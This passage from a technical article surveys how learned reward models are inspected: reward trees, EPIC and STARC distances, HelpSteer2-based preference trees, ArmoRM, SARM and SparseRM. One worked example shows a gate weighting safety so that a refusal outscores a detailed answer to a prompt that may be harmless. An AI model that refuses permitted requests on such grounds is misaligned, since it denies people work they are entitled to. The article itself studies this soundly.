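An unexpected feature may therefore be a proxy for the right one, which is harmless as long as the two continue to agree. Some of the extra features in the Chase tree could be proxies. Its use of closing speed could also be a rough form of shaping, since closing speed measures the change in distance. To check whether a proxy matters, a reader can construct inputs on which the two features disagree and look up their scores.

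### Nearly the same reward, except in one place

Similar structure is also weak evidence that a reward model matches human preferences. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for PointMaze, a task where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot far from the agent, on the opposite side of the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to go there. Agents trained on the true reward scored an average of −5.19, while agents trained on Mirage averaged −30.4.

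In a tree, a fault like this could be a single extra leaf among twenty. A test that samples ordinary behaviour would probably miss it because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, black-box tests of a reward are informative only about the steps they sample. A tree diagram includes every leaf, however rarely an agent reaches it, so a reader who checks the highest-reward leaves first would have a good chance of finding the fault.

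### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Instead of comparing structures by eye, one can calculate how far apart two rewards are while ignoring harmless differences. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation begins by rewriting each reward in a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

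The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The formula adjusts a step's reward using the average rewards for leaving the states where the step starts and ends. Shaping also changes these averages, and those changes exactly cancel its effect on the step's reward. In the corridor, with all four cells equally likely, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 has a reward of −1 before shaping and 0 after. Both rewards become −0.25 in the standard form.

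Next, one takes a large sample of steps and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A small distance from the true reward limits how much worse an agent can do by optimising the learned reward perfectly. The limit is loose, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distance is multiplied by 1,600, by the size of the reward, and by a further number that grows if the sample covers the agents' behaviour poorly.

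The choice of sample matters a great deal for rewards like Mirage:

| Reward in PointMaze | Distance from true reward, random movement | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixture of both | True return of agents trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage seems closer to the true reward than a learned reward that produced good agents when the comparison uses only random movement or only expert runs. Mixing the two reveals Mirage's error, because the expert moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it off the path to the goal.

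EPIC also includes impossible steps, because they might become possible in deployment. This can make harmless differences look serious. The shaping formula would give a jump from cell 1 to cell 3 a reward of 1, but the four-leaf tree gives it 0, as it does for any move right that stops short of cell 4. With that tree's outputs for all 16 pairs of cells, the distance between the two corridor trees is 0.27 instead of 0, although no agent in the corridor can make such jumps.

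*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a distance, DARD, that uses the rules of the environment to test learned rewards closer to their training data. DARD is suitable if those rules won't change much after the comparison.

The distances in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) go further and also ignore differences in how two rewards divide the same average among an action's possible results. They are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. *STARC* also proves that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, which is the most true reward an agent could lose by following the other reward. A small EPIC distance is neither necessary nor sufficient when that loss is measured relative to the range of available returns. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, distance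 correlated with regret at 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

In larger tasks, people have to estimate these distances from samples. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that an exact EPIC calculation needs every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. The STARC researchers estimated distances in Reacher, a simulated robot arm task. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates for a reward with a second target, a random reward and the exact opposite of the true reward were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. This order is right, so the estimates can rank candidate rewards, but a single estimate of 0.9 wouldn't show whether a reward was faulty.

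All these distances compare one reward with another, so they can only show that a learned reward is right if someone already has the right reward. As Jenner and Gleave observe, people mostly learn rewards because they don't have the right one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting large clusters more, since several methods produced similar rewards. But methods that use the same biased labels could produce rewards with the same errors.

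Distances are more promising when combined with interpretation. Gleave and colleagues suggest interpreting one reward in a cluster and extending the conclusions to its neighbours. If a readable tree is very close to a neural reward model on a broad sample of steps, a judgement about the tree probably applies to the network as well. This doesn't require the true reward, because the network is compared with the tree. The judgement could still be wrong for the network if the two differ on steps outside the sample.

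### Simplifying a reward before reading it

Jenner and Gleave use shaping to make a reward easier to read. They search for the potential that turns a reward into its simplest equivalent, then plot the result. "Simplest" can mean that the reward is near zero on most steps, or that it changes little from one step to the next. The method needs only the reward's scores, so it works on any reward model and requires no reference reward.

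They first tested it on 10-by-10 grids. On one grid, the true reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, including random potentials that made the plot very confusing. The method recovered something close to the original each time. It also recovered a reward for following a diagonal path.

Learned rewards were harder to interpret. The researchers trained reward models on synthetic preferences and on demonstrations in the same grids. Simplification usually made the goal a little easier to see in the models trained on preferences, but the plots still looked very noisy. The models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward.

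In mountain car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the researchers plotted rewards over time during expert driving. For one model, they shaped the true reward before generating the preferences, to imitate people who reward progress. Simplification helped most with this model, though some noise remained. When they disguised the true reward with simple shaping, simplification removed the shaping completely and left no noise, so they conclude that the noise in the learned models is probably real error.

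This result is useful for structural inspection because whatever remains after simplification can't be ordinary shaping, if the search worked properly. The remaining error may be too small or too scattered to affect an agent. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so a real agent may behave differently on the simplified reward even though the best policy is the same. They judged readability themselves from the plots and did not test whether simplification helped other people find more faults.

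### Strong and weak signs of a mismatch

The most reliable sign that a learned reward model doesn't match human preferences is that it gives a bad complete run more total reward than a good one from the same starting state. Rescaling the reward, shaping it, or redrawing the tree can't reverse that order. Breakout's reward for missing bricks is therefore strong evidence of a mismatch if a game full of misses gets more total reward than a game full of hits.

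| What a reader finds | Evidence of a mismatch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad run totals more than a good run from the same start | Strong | No harmless change to the reward can cause it |
| A loop that achieves nothing has a positive total | Strong in tasks that should end | The agent can gain by repeating it forever |
| No split uses something people care about | Strong if no other feature stands in for it | The tree scores good and bad cases the same |
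| A split uses an unexpected feature | Weak | The feature may be a stand-in or part of shaping |
| The tree has extra leaves or an odd order of splits | Weak | Another tree may express the same function |
| A leaf has a positive value where people expected a negative one | Weak if all runs have the same length | A constant can change the sign |

Shaping can plausibly explain an odd leaf only if the tree's input describes both the start and the end of a step. A tree that scores single states, like the one for CartPole, can express almost no shaping, so an odd leaf there gives more reason to suspect a difference in preferences.

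A strong sign of mismatch doesn't guarantee visible harm, since the Chase tree had one and its flights were still good. Before rejecting a tree, a reader can write down a good run and a bad run that differ only in the suspect feature, each as long as a run in deployment, and add up the leaf rewards for each by hand.

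## Reward models for text that are split into rated qualities

A threshold tree needs named features, and text has few useful ones. Splits on the number of words, or on whether a certain word appears, would miss most of what people care about in an answer. Some researchers have therefore used a neural network to score each answer on a few named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small rule to turn the scores into a preference.

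Min Li used a decision tree as the rule in *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees*, a January 2025 blog post from RLHFlow. RLHFlow is an open-source project that publishes code and models for RLHF.

### Where the ratings come from

The qualities come from HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 people in the United States rated two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on each quality, in whole numbers. In the table, agreement runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect).

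| Quality | Meaning | Agreement between raters | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall help with the request | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | Relevant facts, without errors | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent expression | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Expertise needed to write it | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | Detail, relative to what the prompt asks for | 0.55 | 0.06 |

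These agreement figures are from after the researchers and their contractor filtered out about half of all ratings. In the first round of collection, agreement on helpfulness was only 0.47.

The raters also compared the two answers directly, marking one as anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) published these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The raters had scored both answers on the five qualities just before comparing them, and the difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their preference.

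### Fitting the tree

Li started from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a neural reward model trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Li retrained only the last layer, using the HelpSteer2 ratings, so that the model produced five estimated ratings instead of one score.

The tree's inputs are the first answer's ratings minus the second's. Each pair has its own label, so standard tree-fitting works without dividing a return among timesteps, which Bewley and Lecue had to do. At each stage, the algorithm chooses the split with the lowest log loss, the same negative-logarithm penalty as in Bradley–Terry fitting. The predicted probability for each side of a split is the share of its pairs in which people preferred the first answer. Suppose people preferred the first answer in 5 of 10 pairs, which gives a loss of 6.9 before any split. A helpfulness split into two groups of 5 pairs,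 with 4 of those preferences in one group and 1 in the other, lowers the loss to 5.0. A verbosity split into equal groups with 3 and 2 lowers it only to 6.7, so the algorithm chooses helpfulness.

Li checked different depths on a validation set and limited the trees to a depth of 3, which allows at most seven splits and eight leaves. Each leaf holds the share of its training pairs in which people preferred the first answer. The finished tree splits first on helpfulness, with thresholds around a gap of 0.03 in either direction. When the gap is large, the tree predicts the choice with over 85% confidence. Li also built a smaller version on Llama-3.1-8B. Its tree also starts with helpfulness, but uses correctness, verbosity and complexity lower down.

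### What a decision path looks like

RLHFlow's page for the smaller model gives an example in which Jane has nine apples to share equally with her two siblings. One answer is 3 apples each, from dividing by three, and the other is 4 each, from dividing by two.

| Quality | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.96 | 2.17 | 1.79 |
| Correctness | 3.97 | 2.20 | 1.77 |
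| Coherence | 3.86 | 3.20 | 0.66 |
| Complexity | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Verbosity | 1.49 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

The model prefers the right answer. An invented tree in the same style shows what a reader would follow:

```
Is the first answer's helpfulness higher by more than 0.03?
 ├─ yes: Is it higher by more than 0.5?
 │        ├─ yes: 90% chance that people prefer the first answer
 │        └─ no:  65%
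 └─ no:  Is it lower by more than 0.03?
          ├─ yes: 20%
          └─ no:  Is the first answer's correctness higher?
                   ├─ yes: 55%
                   └─ no:  45%
```

With the right answer first, the path is "yes, yes, 90%".

Unlike the reward trees in earlier sections, this one compares two texts without scoring either alone, so it can produce circular preferences, which no single score could. Suppose answers A, B and C have helpfulness ratings of 3.00, 3.02 and 3.04, and correctness ratings of 3.3, 3.2 and 3.1. The invented tree prefers A to B and B to C because the helpfulness gaps are small and correctness decides. But it prefers C to A because their helpfulness gap of 0.04 is large enough to decide. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. Comparing every answer with a fixed reference answer could provide one, but the reward would then depend on the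 reference.

A tree's prediction can also depend on the order of the answers. For a gap of −0.04, the invented tree gives the first answer a 20% chance. Swapping the answers should raise this to 80%, but the tree gives 65%. The log loss doesn't prevent this, and the human labels lean slightly toward the second answer, which raters preferred in 41.6% of pairs, compared with 36.5% for the first. A reader can check for both problems using only the tree diagram.

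### Accuracy in January 2025

Li's larger model ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers, in January 2025:

| Reward model | How it reaches a preference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Li's tree, 27B | Five ratings, then a tree | 95.4 |
| QRM, 27B | Five ratings, then a gating network | 94.4 |
| Skywork, 27B | One score | 94.3 |
| Li's tree, 8B | Five ratings, then a tree | 94.5 |
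| Skywork, 8B | One score | 93.1 |

Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* introduces QRM. QRM uses the same Skywork network and the same five qualities, so the readable rule doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. The gain over Skywork could come from the retrained layer as much as the tree, since Li didn't test them separately.

A high RewardBench score also partly reflects agreement with GPT-4, which supplied some of the benchmark's labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their own reward model with an earlier version of the Skywork network on the benchmark's hardest chat questions. The two models scored within about 2 points of each other on questions labelled by people, but Skywork scored 11 to 19 points higher on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that Skywork's training data contained GPT-4's judgements. Li does not report how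 many held-out human choices the trees predict correctly, which would measure the match with people more directly.

### Trees fitted to people and trees fitted to language models

Before building the reward model, Li used trees to compare people with language models acting as judges, using 2,448 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2-Preference and 34 language models, 9 closed and 25 open. Li had each model judge every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and kept only the choices that stayed the same. Even the most consistent model changed its choice on more than 20% of pairs, and 13 models changed theirs on more than half. Li dropped the models that were consistent on less than 20% of pairs.

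Li then fitted one tree to the human choices and one to each model's choices. All the trees used the human ratings as inputs, so they differ only because the choices differ.

| Judge | Top split | Further down |
|---|---|---|
| People | Helpfulness | Correctness, then coherence |
| GPT-4o | Helpfulness | Correctness, then coherence |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verbosity | Correctness |

To make sure these patterns were not due to chance in a single tree, Li refitted each tree 100 times on reshuffled data and averaged the importance of each quality. People depended very little on verbosity, while Llama-3.1-8B and the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B depended on it heavily and gave little weight to helpfulness. The models that agreed most often with people, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, relied mainly on helpfulness and then correctness.

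The order of helpfulness and correctness means little because their ratings are so closely correlated that a small change in the data could reverse it. The verbosity result is more robust because verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness and can't easily serve as a proxy for it.

### Does this avoid the need for a true reward?

In the control tasks, readers could recognise a fault partly because the researchers had a true reward to compare with the tree. Li's comparison has the advantage of not needing a true reward, because its reference is the tree fitted to human choices. The method would work on any reward model. A researcher would record which answer the model scores higher in each pair, fit a tree to those choices, and compare it with the human tree. Li didn't do this for the Skywork network. The trees inside Li's reward models are fitted to human choices, so their resemblance to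 the human tree is weak evidence that the networks share people's preferences.

However, the human tree is not a fully neutral reference, because the people whose choices it predicts had just given the helpfulness ratings themselves. Its top split mostly reflects that people chose the answer they had rated as more helpful. A language model's choices are compared with other people's ratings, and even a sensible person from outside the group would probably seem to depend less on "helpfulness" than the raters did. Fitting a tree to the choices of people who had not given the ratings would show how large this effect is.

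The raters also had instructions to put instruction-following first and correctness second, to penalise unnecessary verbosity, and to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. Li asked the models only which answer was better, so some of the difference in verbosity could come from the instructions. Giving the models the same instructions would test this.

The human tree also isn't proof that people ignored length. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that raters wrote for their choices, and 23.6% of them mentioned verbosity. People may want more detail in some cases and less in others, so that their preferences nearly cancel out on average. The tree can't represent this well because its inputs are only the differences between two answers' ratings. Verbosity ratings of 4 and 2 differ by as much as ratings of 2 and 0, but the longer answer in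 the first pair may be padded, while the shorter answer in the second may be missing information.

The order-swapping filter also makes the model and human trees harder to compare. If a model was consistent on 40% of pairs, its tree is fitted only to those pairs, while the human tree can also be fitted to pairs the filter removed for that model. Refitting the human tree to each model's remaining pairs would make the comparison fairer.

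Finally, two trees can match because both judges share a fault, or because the fault involves something outside HelpSteer2's five rated qualities, such as flattery. Only 1.4% of the written reasons mentioned an answer agreeing with the user or matching the user's style, but people don't always notice what influenced them.

So the comparison can show how a judge differs from a particular group of raters without needing a true reward. Someone must still decide whether the difference is a fault, which is easy for a heavy preference for long answers but would be harder for, for example, a preference for complexity. Li also warns that people's preferences vary, and that disagreeing with these raters doesn't make a model poorly aligned.

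### ArmoRM: weights that change with the prompt

Li's method of estimating the ratings comes from ArmoRM, an earlier RLHFlow model described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). ArmoRM was trained to score each answer on 19 objectives from eight datasets. The objectives include the five HelpSteer qualities, safety, honesty and code readability. People rated answers on some objectives, and GPT-4 rated them on others.

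A second network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the weight, $r_i$ is the score on objective $i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets a penalty for verbosity. The reason for a gate is that safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and for little when it asks for help with algebra.

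Ignoring the penalty, suppose the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness a weight of 0.2. A refusal that scores 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness gets 0.84, and a detailed answer that scores 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets 0.42. If the weights were 0.1 and 0.9, the detailed answer would win by 0.84 to 0.28. A reader who thinks the prompt was harmless can see that the refusal won in the first case because of the weight on safety.

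ArmoRM's breakdown is exact for a single prompt, but it doesn't show why the gate produced those weights or what weights it would produce for the next prompt, because the gate is itself a neural network with three hidden layers. Li's tree is the same for every prompt, so a reader can read the whole rule at once. With ArmoRM, the reader has to sample prompts and look at the weights for each, which is closer to a behavioural test.

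The weights can also mislead. If nearly all answers are coherent, as they are in HelpSteer2, coherence will decide few comparisons even if its weight is large. The weights also don't show the penalty for verbosity. In an invented example, helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.5, and correctness has a weight of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.25. The reward then falls by 0.4 for each point of verbosity (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25).

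ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in June 2024, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. Wang, Xiong and colleagues hoped that people could use the breakdown to check whether a reward model makes decisions the way people do, but they tested only ArmoRM's accuracy. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) analysed ArmoRM's internal components. The gate makes this analysis harder because no single direction inside the network corresponds to the reward.

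A much simpler rule can also work. To train a language model, the HelpSteer2 researchers combined their ratings into

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

On the apple question, the formula would give the right answer 7.5 and the wrong one 4.6. It fits on one line and applies to every prompt. Because it scores each answer separately, it avoids the circular preferences that a tree can have. The researchers chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, so the weights don't directly measure what people value.

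### A readable rule with opaque inputs

All of these rules are readable, but the scores they use come from a large neural network. If the network gives confident but wrong answers an extra half point for helpfulness, the tree will rank them higher, and the decision path will show greater helpfulness as the reason. The tree would look the same if the helpfulness scores were sound.

In ArmoRM, for example, Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the 19 objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, so scores named for other qualities also favoured length. They discovered this by calculating correlations, and no choice of non-negative weights could have removed the preference for length. Their penalty brings the correlation to zero on average over one reference dataset, but it could still leave a preference for length on some kinds of prompt and penalise useful detail on others.

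The five scores in Li's model are also less separate than their names suggest. A new last layer computes all five from the same internal features, which Skywork's developers had already trained to predict preferences, so a bias in those features could affect several scores at once. The thresholds make this worse because a helpfulness gap of 0.03 can change the path through the tree, although people rated answers in whole points. A tiny error in the scores could then send a close pair to a different leaf.

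The helpfulness score may largely determine the decision. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one reward model on all five qualities and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, 93.0 against 92.4. If helpfulness determines nearly all of the decision, a tree that starts with that score is easy to read but explains little.

Splitting the reward makes some faults easier to locate. One can pad an answer with repetition and see whether its helpfulness score rises along with its verbosity score. One can also fit the tree twice to the same human choices, once with the network's scores and once with people's own ratings. If the two trees differ, the network's scores are a likely cause. Li's two reward trees may differ for this reason, since both were fitted to human choices but only the smaller model's tree is described as using verbosity.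 That split could reflect a bias towards length, or it could equally correct for a helpfulness score that overrates long answers. To tell which, the reader would need to see which way the split goes and then test the helpfulness score.

### Checks on length, and later work

Researchers have checked for length bias more than any other. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a network trained to estimate verbosity separately is less likely to confuse it with quality. Training results give this argument some support. One language model's answers averaged 1,729 characters at the start. They averaged 1,506 after training with a reward model that used the five HelpSteer2 ratings, and 1,843 after training by the same algorithm with an ordinary single-score reward model. But the two reward models also differed in their base networks and training data, and the language model with shorter answers did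 worse on a test of difficult questions. Neither reward model used a tree, and Li doesn't report a similar test for the tree models.

No later project seems to have extended Li's trees, but several have changed one half of the design. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) keeps the five HelpSteer2 qualities, estimates them with a language model, and lets the target values vary to suit people with different preferences. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rated qualities with features found inside the network.

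*Preference learning in shades of gray* adds response length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score and similarity to the prompt to the usual numerical representation of the text. A computer can count length exactly, so errors can't go unnoticed in that input as they can in a helpfulness score. The researchers found a slight preference for longer and more positive answers, but it was too small to explain the model's decisions. The rest of the representation is still opaque, and they had to use explanation methods after training to interpret it.

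*RewardExplainer* (2026) replaces the fixed list of qualities with reasons proposed by a language model for why a reward model preferred one answer. These include shortcuts such as unnecessary length, formatting or a confident tone. Unlike "more helpful", each reason has to describe something that a small edit could add or remove, so one can test it by editing the answer and seeing whether the reward changes.

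## Features and components inside neural reward models

A neural reward model consists of layers of unlabeled numbers, without the readable splits and leaves of a decision tree. Some researchers have mapped which parts of the input affect the score. Others have divided the score among the network's internal parts and tried to name those parts.

### Maps of what affects the score

Michaud, Gleave and Russell believed that *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* was the first work to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. They expected rewards to be easier to interpret than policies, because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. In an example they borrowed from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can't predict each turn, but can predict that they will end up at the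 airport.

The researchers used saliency maps to form hypotheses about a reward model, then tested them with handmade inputs. A gradient map shows how much a tiny change to each pixel affects the reward. An occlusion map shows how much blurring each region of the image affects it. Gradient maps suit small grids, where single pixels matter, and occlusion maps suit game screens, where each object covers many pixels.

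Each reward network was fitted directly to the true reward for every step of an expert's behaviour, not learned from preferences. This should produce a more accurate reward than noisy human comparisons would.

In the first task, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 image to a goal that is either in the top left or the bottom right corner. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which it then covers up. The true formula therefore finds the goal in the image from before the step and the agent in the image from after it. But the gradient maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image from after the step. The researchers guessed that the network gave 0 if it could detect a goal and 1 if it couldn't. They then made three inputs that never occur in the task:

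| Hand-made step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| There is no goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| There are two goals and the agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| There are many goals and the agent reaches one | 1 | Negative |

The first two results fit the guess. The third refined it by showing that the network subtracted reward when goals were visible rather than adding reward when they were absent. The maps alone couldn't have revealed this, since they show how strongly each pixel affects the reward but not the rule that connects the pixels to the reward.

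The researchers say this discovery surprised them, but they recognised it as a fault because they knew from the true formula that the earlier image should matter.

This is the grid-world reward mentioned earlier, which trained good agents despite its fault. It did so even in a version of the grid world with a goal in both corners. There, the reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so the agent still did best by reaching a goal.

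The researchers also made occlusion maps for two Atari games. In Breakout, the ball's position affected the predicted reward most, as expected. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display had the largest effect. Seaquest updates the displayed score on the same step as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the reward.

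When the researchers removed the display, the learned reward became much noisier in Seaquest and stayed the same in Breakout, as the maps suggested. The maps were a poor guide to how well agents would play, though:

| Game | Score display | Return, agent trained on true reward | Return, agent trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
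| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Agents trained on the learned Breakout reward earned less than 40% of the return achieved with the true reward, although the maps would have led a reader to trust that reward and worry about the Seaquest one. In Seaquest, the learned reward came closer to the true one after the display was removed. The table gives no margins of error, so the difference between 41% and 58% could be due to chance.

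Michaud and colleagues explain that these maps treat every change in the reward as equally important, even harmless ones such as rescaling. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states might barely change the output, but it changes what the agent should do. They suggest basing a better method on measures such as EPIC.

### The score as a weighted sum

Most reward models for text are language models with a new final layer. As the network processes an answer, it keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). In the Llama models with 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. Every layer adds something to the lists. The final layer then takes the list for the last token, $h$, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, and adds up the results:

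$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Because $h$ is the sum of what the layers added, the reward is also a sum with one part for each layer. Here is an invented example with two numbers per list, weights of 2 and −1, and $b$ equal to 0:

| Part of the network | What it adds to the list | Its share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Layer 2 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| Total | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |

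Unlike a saliency map, this split is exact, although many of these models rescale $h$ just before the final layer, so it holds for one text at a time, using that text's scale. Nadaf points out that the split makes reward models easier to analyse in some ways than ordinary language models, which output a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens instead of a single number.

We can know that layer 2 contributed 1 to the reward without knowing which quality of the answer was responsible. To split the reward into parts that people can name, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites $h$ as a combination of a few features from a very large set. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, its share of the reward is $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$. The shares don't add up exactly to the reward, because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce $h$ perfectly.

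### SARM: a reward built from named features

Zhang and colleagues made this split exact in their model, SARM, by building the features into the reward. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million passages of web text. The larger version has 65,536 features and keeps only the 192 most active ones for each text. They then removed every layer above the middle and gave each feature a weight, so that the reward is

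$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. They trained the weights and the remaining layers on ordinary preference pairs, so nobody had to rate answers on separate qualities, as ArmoRM requires.

The names came last. The researchers ran the finished model on a separate set of answers, collected the passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what the passages had in common. They published four features as examples:

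| Name | Weight (in ten-thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

The weights have the signs most people would want, but the feature names don't fit the example passages very well. One of the three passages given for "ethical considerations" is a stock offer to help with any other questions. If the feature responds to sign-offs like this, the model rewards a polite formula, and a reader who trusted the name wouldn't notice. One of the passages for "derogatory and offensive" is advice to keep a low profile and use aliases, which may be dubious but isn't offensive. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues show a "profanity" feature that also responds to a sentence about deciding to stop cussing, so a negative weight on that feature would lower that sentence's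 score too.

This design didn't reduce accuracy. The larger SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model and 66.5 for ArmoRM, which each have 7.5 billion. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features seem to help. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, lower than all the larger open models in the comparison.

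Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight changes preferences as expected. They chose the feature that best separated preferred from rejected answers to safety prompts in one benchmark, and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a different benchmark, the rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose, while those for all other answers hardly changed. The formula already implies that rewards rise for texts that activate the feature, so the more interesting finding is that the feature was active mainly on good answers to safety prompts, in data the researchers hadn't used to choose it. They report how the rewards changed, but not whether the model ranked more pairs correctly.

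None of this detected an unknown mismatch. The researchers used safety labels to find a safety-related feature, and the example features confirm expected preferences. The sign-offs under "ethical considerations" look more like an undiscovered fault than anything the paper discusses. Adding the same sign-off to a set of answers and comparing their scores with and without it would test this.

### SparseRM: useful directions without names

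In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and use sparse autoencoders trained by other researchers. They score each feature by how much more often it is active on preferred answers than on rejected ones, so a feature that is active on 60% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones scores 0.4. They keep the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest. For a new text, they measure how far $h$ points in each of the 256 features' directions, and a small network turns these measurements into a reward.

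The method is cheap because it trains less than 1% as many parameters as an ordinary reward model. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the language model, it was the most accurate of the models tested on truthfulness and beat most of them on two safety datasets. But the researchers' own comparisons suggest that the features don't deserve much of the credit:

| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
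|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All of $h$, without an autoencoder | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions came within 3 percentage points of the chosen ones, so a set of directions can predict preferences well even if none of them has a clear meaning. When the researchers used the reward models to filter training data for a language model, the results were 0.3 to 1.2 points better with the chosen directions than with all of $h$. They attribute this to the chosen directions being more stable on texts that differ from those in the training set.

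SparseRM is less transparent than SARM. Its small network has a hidden layer of 512 units that mixes the 256 numbers, so no feature has a single weight to look up. The main experiments also don't name the features, or change one to see whether preferences change. Liu and colleagues used known labels to find features that match known preferences, so this method can't reveal a preference nobody had thought of.

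### A large share with no effect

A component's share of the score doesn't show how the score would change without that component. In a single-author preprint, Nadaf compared the share with the change in ArmoRM and a Skywork model, using reward-lens, a software library for analysing reward models. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately.

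Nadaf first calculated the components' shares for about 695 pairs of answers per model. The last MLP had one of the ten largest shares in at least 192 of every 200 pairs about helpfulness, safety or correctness. In the Skywork model, the gap between the two answers typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. These results suggest that the reward forms near the end of the network.

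Next, Nadaf ran the preferred answer through the model again, replaced one component's activity with its activity on the rejected answer, and recorded the change in reward. If components with larger shares also had larger effects, the rank correlation between share and effect would be close to 1.

| Pair of answers | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
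| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest share, 5.60, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP, whose share was unremarkable, changed the reward by 30.31.

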